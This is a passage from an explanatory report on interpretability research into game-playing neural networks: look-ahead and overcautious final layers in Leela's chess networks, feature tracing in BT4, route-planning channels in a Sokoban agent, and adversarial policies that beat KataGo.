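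If there were only three squares, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. On a real board, each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights. The second part of the layer, called the feed-forward part, processes each square separately.

The network's last step scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Any information that affects the score must have reached one of those two squares by then.

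This design also made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an older kind of network of about the same size, measured in matches of 2,000 games. Some of the gain probably comes from an adjustment to the attention scores that reflects how chess pieces move. In small test networks, this adjustment added 83 Elo points over a simpler way of encoding where the squares are.

The designers therefore built in some knowledge of the board but none of strategy, and got a network that was both stronger and easier to study. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that more capable networks must be harder to explain. However, the adjustment depends on the whole position, which makes it harder to explain why a head gave a particular square a high score.

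### Looking ahead without a search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network itself works out future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They switched off Leela's search and used only the network's move probabilities. Without search, the network is still rated above 2600 on Lichess.

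The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the puzzles a weaker Leela network could solve. Of the rest, they kept only those the main network solved, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

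Their main method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, so that the right move is no longer best. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
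4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

If the probability falls a lot, the activations on that square held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues picked changes that had a large effect on the main network and a small effect on the weaker one, to target what the main network does better.

They measured the effects in log odds, the natural log of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers also patched the other squares. The most influential of these in each puzzle, excluding the square where the first move lands and the one they had changed, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent. So when the network chooses the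 knight move to g6, the activations on h4 have an unusually large effect, although the rook will not go there until White's next turn.

That information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head, number 12 in layer 12, often carries it. They set just one of the head's 4,096 weights to zero, the one that passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18. That is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less. In most puzzles the effect of the single weight was smaller, so the information presumably has other routes.

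Other heads seem to compute the effects of the third move. The researchers found that 78 of the 360 heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was by a rook, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Doing the same to heads for a different kind of piece had little effect.

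Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. Unlike the linear probes used on AlphaZero, it compared the activations of two squares. Given the square where the first move lands, it identified the third move's landing square correctly 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was correct 15 per cent of the time on a network with random weights.

The probe shows that the network contains the information, and the interventions show that the network uses it. But the puzzles were unusual. They were difficult, the network had solved all of them, and in 83 per cent the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47 per cent, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The square of the opponent's reply also mattered less than it should have if the network worked through the line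 move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not find out exactly how it looks ahead.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. A probe found the seventh move slightly better in the trained network than in a random one, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

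The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move went somewhere else, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In longer lines without checkmate, a different head in the same layer mattered more. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out.

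Cruz also looked at 609 positions with two good lines, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one line and that the lines compete, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

Cruz could not say whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The difference may not matter much for explaining one decision, because the rook's arrival on h4 is part of the reason for the knight move either way. It matters more for predicting what the network will do in unfamiliar positions, where a general method should keep working but a collection of patterns might not. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. Researchers have a much fuller account of planning in a small network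 that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

A good move found inside the network may not be the one it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the same Leela network with a technique called the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if it stopped early. The researchers take the activations after a given layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and pass the result to the part of the network that scores moves. They keep the later layers' rescaling steps because without them the activations would not be in the form this part requires.

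This gives a complete set of move probabilities for every layer. The researchers could therefore enter each layer in a tournament as if it were a separate player:

| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, barely changes in the middle layers, and then more than doubles in the last few. A chess player can also follow how the top-ranked moves change. In one puzzle, the early layers ranked captures highest, layer 9 ranked a check highest, layer 12 ranked a quiet rook move highest, and only the full network put the winning knight sacrifice first.

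In other puzzles, which the researchers call "forgotten", the right move ranked first in a middle layer but dropped lower in later layers. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution once it was given the first move.

Some of these could be lucky guesses. The solution was a capture in 77.9 per cent of forgotten puzzles and a check in 76.9 per cent, and a layer that favours captures and checks will sometimes pick the right move without computing why it wins. But in 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, well past the stage where the network simply favours captures, and only the final feed-forward part displaced it.

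The researchers also repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important. Setting the same single attention weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. The probe found the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, partly because the right move started with a lower probability. The look-ahead was still mostly working, so something else must have changed the answer.

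### Too much caution

In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions, the player has to sacrifice material. The network usually chose a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. Yet in 97 per cent of cases, its value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose.

To test whether the network was too cautious, the researchers measured how each layer's move probabilities would change Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that endangered the opponent's king or created threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting the moving side's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

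This was still a correlation, so they changed the activations directly. For each concept, they calculated the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the network favour the concept more. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions, not puzzles, and then used it to adjust the activations of one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × (average size of the activations) × (direction of length 1)

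A negative α reduces the concept's influence on the network. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats in layer 13, just before the last layer, with α = −0.5, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share that the network solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent when the researchers chose α on one half and tested it on the other. Random directions helped far less.

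This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't prove that the adjustment only uncovers answers the network had already found. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. On the full general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved.

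Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to imitate a search, so it might have favoured the quiet moves simply because the search did. To test this simpler explanation, the researchers ran the search with its original training settings on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the right move received 93.1 per cent of the visits, and it had the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would therefore have learned to play the solution. They most likely never did, and the network instead chose the kind of move that works well in ordinary games.

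The researchers can describe this habit and weaken it, but they have not found its mechanism. They saw forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but intervened in only one.

Knowing about the habit also doesn't make the next error easy to predict. In the general set, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones. But the network solved about 2,300 puzzles involving a sacrifice, out of 8,860 solved in total, and failed only 1,140 puzzles of any kind. Someone who expected it to fail every puzzle involving a sacrifice would be wrong at least two times out of three.

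### Why not just remove the caution?

Removing the last layer would not be worthwhile, because the network would lose about 600 Elo points. Training on puzzle solutions alone also weakened a larger Leela network, BT4. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found that this training raised BT4's accuracy on new puzzles from 93.85 to 96.80 per cent, but made it 258 Elo points weaker in complete games played without search. The steering result also came from puzzles, so it may be weak evidence about whether a less cautious network would play better chess.

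They had more success when they let the network play against itself without search and penalised it for abandoning moves it had previously rated highly. Puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

The original BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions, and in 71 per cent of these the right move was its second choice. That is consistent with a good move falling from first choice late in the calculation, but also with an ordinary close decision. The extra training corrected 1,595 of the errors, but none of the 390 in which the right move had started with a probability below 5 per cent. Miłosz and colleagues suspect that their training does much the same as the steering, but they did not look inside the network to check.

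### A checkmate at 28.8 per cent

Earlier studies had found important squares, a few attention heads and a general tendency towards caution. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a decision through every layer of BT4.

A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate each part of the network using sparse features, which are directions in the activations of which only a few are active at a time. For a feed-forward part with input x, the calculation is

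z = the 30 largest values of (Ax + a), with all the others set to zero

output ≈ Bz + b

Training chooses A, B, a and b to make the output as close as possible to the original part's output. Each z is the strength of one feature. Each feed-forward part has 16,384 features in its replacement, but at most 30 are active on any square. The researchers built similar replacements for the attention parts, and these replacements show where on the board the information came from.

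In another position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent for a queen capture on d7.

The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 guards h7 and the knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending that square. The researchers found features for both facts. Three attention features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer in all three features reduced the probability of the checkmate from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, and pushing the activations strongly against the features reduced it to 0.7 per cent.

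Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3 per cent. This kind of explanation was missing for AlphaGo's move 37. It includes a reason for the move, which the researchers could check by altering it and observing that the move changed sensibly.

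The most surprising influence was White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. When the researchers switched off the feature that detected this pawn, the probability of checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent. Removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7 per cent.

Lin and colleagues explain this as "defensive fixation". The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and helps to shield the king, so the network treats White's position as secure and gives less weight to immediate action. Switching off the pawn feature weakened a later feature connected with queen exchanges by 37 per cent. But when they suppressed that later feature directly, the checkmate gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they intervened on the pawn feature. They have clearly found a cause of the error, but their account of how it leads to the wrong move explains only a small part of the effect.

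The error is also rare. In tests by Miłosz and colleagues, BT4 found 99.94 per cent of checkmates in one move. The example is useful because BT4 went wrong in a position that people can easily understand, but it may not be typical of how the network chooses moves.

The method also worked on a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used as an example. Features for a rook attack on h4 were active, and an attention feature carried this information back to g6. This supports the earlier finding with a different method and a larger network.

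### How well the descriptions fit

Lin and colleagues asked three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, to score features from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were looking at. Consistency meant how far the positions that activated a feature had something in common:

| What the players scored | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, feed-forward | 4.15 | 2.25 |
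| Sparse features, attention | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Original neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The sparse features were much easier to recognise than the network's own neurons. But a player can see a common theme and still describe it wrongly, so the researchers also turned some descriptions into rules that a computer could check. These rules let them measure precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the description, and recall, the share of squares fitting the description on which the feature is active.

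| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| A square that an enemy rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square that the chosen move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Suppose 1,000 squares fit the description of the rook feature. The feature will be active on about 238 of them and on perhaps two others. When it is active, the description is almost certainly right, but someone who knew only the description would expect it to be active on the other 762 squares too.

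Low recall therefore suggests that a description is true but too broad. The network may have divided "squares that a rook defends" among several features, each active in a more specific situation that nobody has identified. The test also ignored weak activations, which would lower recall. Either way, the descriptions are better for explaining a decision afterwards than for predicting one, because a person can't tell from them when a feature will activate.

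### Skill level and deeper layers

Explanations of this kind may also depend on how strongly the network is playing. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied this in Maia-3, which has the same basic design as Leela's newer networks. Maia-3 learned to imitate human players, and its input includes the rating of the player it should imitate, so a researcher can change its level of play without changing its weights.

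Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. The average depth of the calculation is then

sum of (layer number × effect of the heads in that layer) / sum of all the effects

If the heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

Litman tested forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 steps. One early head kept contributing about the same amount, while later heads became more important.

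The depth also increased with rating for blunders, even though they became less likely, so the increase does not seem to come simply from the network growing more confident in good moves. Difficulty does not seem to be the reason either, since the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

Litman did not test Leela or remove any feed-forward parts, and the shift was modest, at less than one layer in an eight-layer network. Still, a researcher's map of the heads behind a knight fork at a rating of 700 would be inaccurate at 2500. If stronger networks also rearrange their calculations, researchers may have to redo part of the mapping for each new version.

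### The rest of the network, and the search

Researchers can now explain parts of some decisions and the likely cause of one kind of error, but they are a long way from explaining the whole network. BT4's replacement parts contain nearly half a million features, and Lin and colleagues published rule checks for 21 of them. The replacements are also imperfect. They account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the original outputs at every layer, but in some middle layers the attention replacements leave a substantial share unexplained, which could include something important.

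Explaining one move also explains little about another, even in the same position. Lin and colleagues picked the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7 per cent of their combined features. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the analysis still has to be redone for each move.

These results concern the network on its own, but Leela normally plays with a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that the full engine solves forgotten puzzles if it searches for long enough. The last layer helps on puzzles the network already solves, but it slows the engine down on forgotten ones because the search starts with the moves the network prefers. An error in the network may therefore delay the engine without changing the move it plays.

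Search also multiplies how much there is to explain. The training games for BT4 came from searches of 600 positions per move. Lin and colleagues kept 200 features to explain one move in one position, so explaining a search of that size would involve roughly 120,000 features if every position needed as many. The explanation would also have to cover the value output, which helps decide where the search goes next, but these studies traced only the move probabilities.

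## Sokoban: a small planning network explained in detail

Leela's network may be hard to explain because it learned for itself, or just because it has 109 million weights. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a useful comparison because it also learned without advice on strategy but has only 1.29 million weights, about 85 times fewer.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

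### An agent with no planner built in

The design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), by Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind. They chose a flexible network and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to train it to plan. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent is not given a search algorithm or a copy of the rules. In later versions, it gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

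The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. The network keeps these activations from one step to the next and updates them three times before each move. Each update is called a "tick". The network uses the same weights at every square and every tick, except in a final part that turns the channels into a move.

### Reading the plan off the board

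Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for a plan in the activations. For each square, the probes were trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers are known only once the level is over, so a successful probe has found a prediction of the agent's own behaviour.

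Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square, compared with 16,384 for the AlphaZero probes. The probes still did far better than ones trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square in that square's own activations.

The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several can grow at once. In one level, the network at first planned to push a box down into a corridor and then right to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have reached the box's left side to push it right. Over the following ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked.

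To test whether the plan controls the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along that route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Route they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
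|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strongest in the last layer. Results with random directions varied widely between attempts, so the 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

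In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent of the same design and tried similar interventions in difficult standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases. In 82.5 per cent, at least one of the alternative directions worked without obviously getting the box stuck. For the agent's own path, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The agent's path may depend mostly on the plan for the boxes, so changing the path alone has little effect when there is still a lot to push.

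Their probe also predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

### What extra thinking time adds

Researchers can give the agent time to think by showing it the same board several times before its first move. Six such steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and of hard levels from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent. These are net gains. Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote both probing studies, says in the AXRP interview *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* (2025) that the agent also fails some levels it would have solved without the extra time.

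During these steps, the plan becomes longer and more accurate. In the levels that the agent solves only with extra time, it pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early if it doesn't get that time.

The agent also learned to take extra thinking time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. From the moves alone, this might look like a fault, since every step loses points. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps beforehand eliminated about 75 per cent of these early circles. They also found that the plan improved about 60 per cent faster during a circle than during comparable steps elsewhere.

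### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan back to the weights that produce it. They could read the plan without probes because single channels, which they call path channels, hold parts of it. For example, a "box-right" channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry plans. Twenty of these are for pushing boxes in a single direction, 10 are for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Another 16 mark things such as targets or pick out the next move, and 21 have no label. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover pushes 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan two different pushes that start from the same square at different times.

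Small grids of weights called kernels connect the channels. A 3 × 3 kernel calculates a square's new activation from the old activations of that square and its eight neighbours. The kernels for box-right channels pass activation one square to the right, which is where a box lands when it is pushed right. They also pass activation to the left, which lets a route grow backwards from a target. People can read from these weights that a push moves a box by one square, a rule the network learned without it being programmed in.

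In one small level, a box has two equally good routes to a target, down and then right, or right and then down. The network chooses between them as follows:

1. It detects the box and the target and activates parts of both routes. On the box's square, the box-down and box-right channels are about equally active.
2. The kernels extend both routes in straight lines from each end. Weaker kernels add the turns. The routes stop growing at the target and at walls.
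3. On the box's square, the two channels suppress each other until only one remains active.
4. The kernels spread this choice along the route, and the other route fades.
5. The agent's channels copy the winning route, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Other channels pick out the move for the agent's current square, and the network plays it.

An invented example shows how the third step can settle a near-tie. Suppose each channel's new activation is 1.5 times its old activation minus 0.8 times its rival's. If box-down starts at 0.60 and box-right at 0.50, the first update changes them to 0.50 and 0.27. After the second, box-down is at 0.53 and box-right is almost zero.

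The network chose down in this level because the box-down channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the box-right channels. This difference fully explains the choice, but it has nothing to do with which route is better. Removing the kernels between the two directions left both routes active.

### Dropping a bad route

The network uses the same kernels to abandon bad routes. A wall produces negative activation in the path channels, and the kernels pass it back along the route that led there. This erases the last few steps and lets another route grow. In one test level, forcing the activations at a wall to be positive made the network plan a route through the wall.

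They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones. Negative activations in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between routes.

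It is less clear whether the network is searching. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that it was not, because the researchers could not find a value for each competing plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the path activations work partly like values, since they determine which route the network keeps. But the activations do not measure a route's length, even though training penalised every step.

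The researchers therefore expected the network to take whichever route connected first, even if it was longer. They tested this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares by giving the network partly finished plans for both. It took the longer route when each plan had two squares left, but switched to the shorter one when the longer plan had three left and the shorter had two. Shorter routes usually connect first in ordinary play, so it looks as if the network picks them because they are short. The test covered only one level, but the researchers used the mechanism to predict a choice that someone watching ordinary play would probably have got wrong.

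Knowing the mechanism also helped them find and repair a failure. The network can't solve some simple but very large levels, because activation fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights of the relevant kernels by 1.2 let it solve one zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, where before it had failed above 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

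### How complete the account is

The researchers say they have only partially reverse-engineered the network. They cannot explain how it decides to switch from one box to another partway through a plan. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Their tests support the main division of the channels but leave gaps. Interfering with the 59 planning channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. They also predicted the activations from simple features, such as where the boxes were and where they would go. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. They consider these figures lower bounds, because the features ignore differences in strength. The pattern for extending a route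 is an average over many kernels, and most individual box-down kernels do not match it.

A stricter test would be to write a program from the explanation alone and check whether it solves the same levels as the network. That would come close to Lillicrap and Kording's standard of a description good enough to replace the network.

The work was laborious for such a small network. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand, and their notes include entries such as "some box-left-moves?" and "unclear". The first version of this account appeared about eleven months after their 2024 study. They could partly automate the labelling with a method that looks for channels that predict future moves. Its labels matched the hand labels only moderately, scoring 73.7 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same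 design, so the researchers did not have to start again for each training run.

### Size and other differences

The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, and researchers can still explain much of how it does so. Learning does not, therefore, make a network unreadable by itself. The comparison with Leela fits the idea that size is the main obstacle:

| | Sokoban network | Leela network |
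|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.29 million | 109 million |
| Furthest planning found | About 50 steps | About the seventh move |
| Parts identified | 75 of 96 channels | Some attention heads |
| How it plans | Known in outline, with gaps | Mostly unknown |

According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, other studies of tiny networks, such as those that only add numbers, can be very thorough, but studies of large language models explain simpler processes, often for one input at a time.

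However, the Sokoban network and Leela differ in more than size. The Sokoban network reuses its weights at every square and tick, so an explanation of one kernel applies in many places, while each of Leela's 15 layers has its own weights. A Sokoban plan also fits on one map of arrows because boxes move only when the agent pushes them, whereas a chess plan has to allow for different replies by the opponent. The Sokoban network fails more than half of the hard levels, so it is not an example of a superhuman system that people can understand. A fairer test of the effect of size would be to train much larger networks on Sokoban and repeat the analysis.

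Developers may not always need a larger network. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that agents that carry activations from step to step did best at Sokoban with two to four layers, while agents without this memory benefited from more layers. The best agent with memory had four layers and outperformed the best one without it, which had eight.

### Reaching a network hundreds of times larger

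Researchers could not label a much larger network by hand. The sparse-feature model of Leela's BT4 network has nearly half a million features, about 5,000 times the Sokoban network's 96 channels. If each took ten minutes to label, one person could label the channels in 16 hours but would need about 40 years of full-time work to label the features. The connections are a bigger problem, since 96 channels form about 4,600 pairs and half a million features form about 125 billion.

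Automatic labelling would help only if researchers knew what to look for. In Sokoban, they could guess that a plan would consist of directions attached to squares. A similar guess, that information is stored cell by cell, would have failed for the eight-layer transformer in Kniazev and Fijalkow's *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026). That network learned from worked Sudoku solutions and organises its information by rows, columns and boxes. Kniazev and Fijalkow identified the neurons that detect when only one digit is possible in a cell, but they first had to discover how the network organises information. A method for much larger networks would have to discover this automatically and then test its explanations with interventions.

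AI systems might take over some of this work. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest the Sokoban network as a possible test case for automated interpretability. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has since turned the main findings of Bush and colleagues into a list of criteria, including whether plans grow from both ends and whether the network revises a route that will not work. An AI system's explanation is easier to check for this network than for one that nobody has explained, because people already know the answers.

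## KataGo: weaknesses its developers did not foresee

Once researchers understood how the Sokoban network extends its routes, they could explain why it failed on very large levels and partly repair it. Nobody had a comparable explanation of KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. KataGo learns mainly through self-play, with a method like AlphaZero's. It plays ordinary games far better than any person, but it had a weakness that made it lose to opponents who could barely play Go.

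### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, for this one purpose:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, which does not learn from the games.
2. On each turn, the adversary runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
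3. Training uses only the positions where it is the adversary's turn, so the adversary learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

This requires running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not looking at its weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary soon learned to win by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. On average, KataGo's network estimated that it was 134.5 points ahead when it was one move from losing by 86. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a weakness that was much harder to repair.

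### A ring of stones

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with none left comes off the board. In this invented position, X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the adversary's, and the dot is an empty point:

```
O O O O O O
O X X X X O
O X O O X O
O X O . X O
O X X X X O
O O O O O O
```

KataGo's twelve stones form a ring around three of the adversary's stones, and the ring has one liberty left. Whichever side moves next plays there, which captures all twelve stones if it is the adversary and the three stones inside if it is KataGo.

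Rings in real games are much larger. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then slowly surrounds KataGo's stones. In one game that the researchers analysed, the adversary began its small group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

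More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Search usually recovers the puzzle solutions that Leela's network overrides, but in KataGo's games with 10 million simulations, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on a network that rates the ring as safe. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions where it still had a winning move, it chose a losing move every time.

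The adversary is otherwise a weak player. It earned a novice's rank in more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS, and a novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

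### Who found the flaw, and how

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

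KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a head start of two stones and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move. The deciding game was mostly a contest over territory, without fierce fighting.

Pelrine's success means that people can explain this weakness in a useful way. The instruction "Make it surround a small group, then surround the ring" is short enough to teach and predicts KataGo's loss before the game starts, whereas the explanations of AlphaGo's move 37 were never that useful.

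The explanation came from watching games rather than from examining the network. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw. The researchers learned of it only after training the adversary. Such rings are very rare in normal play, and nobody had known that an opponent could produce them at will.

Probing would probably have missed this weakness too, because Go players do not normally judge a position by whether a group forms a ring, so nobody would have thought to look for that concept. The adversary found the weakness without anyone having to name the concept first. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's, so this way of finding failures can at least benefit from cheaper computing. A person still had to study the games to see what the losses had in common, much as Roycroft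 did with his endgame table.

### What happens inside the network

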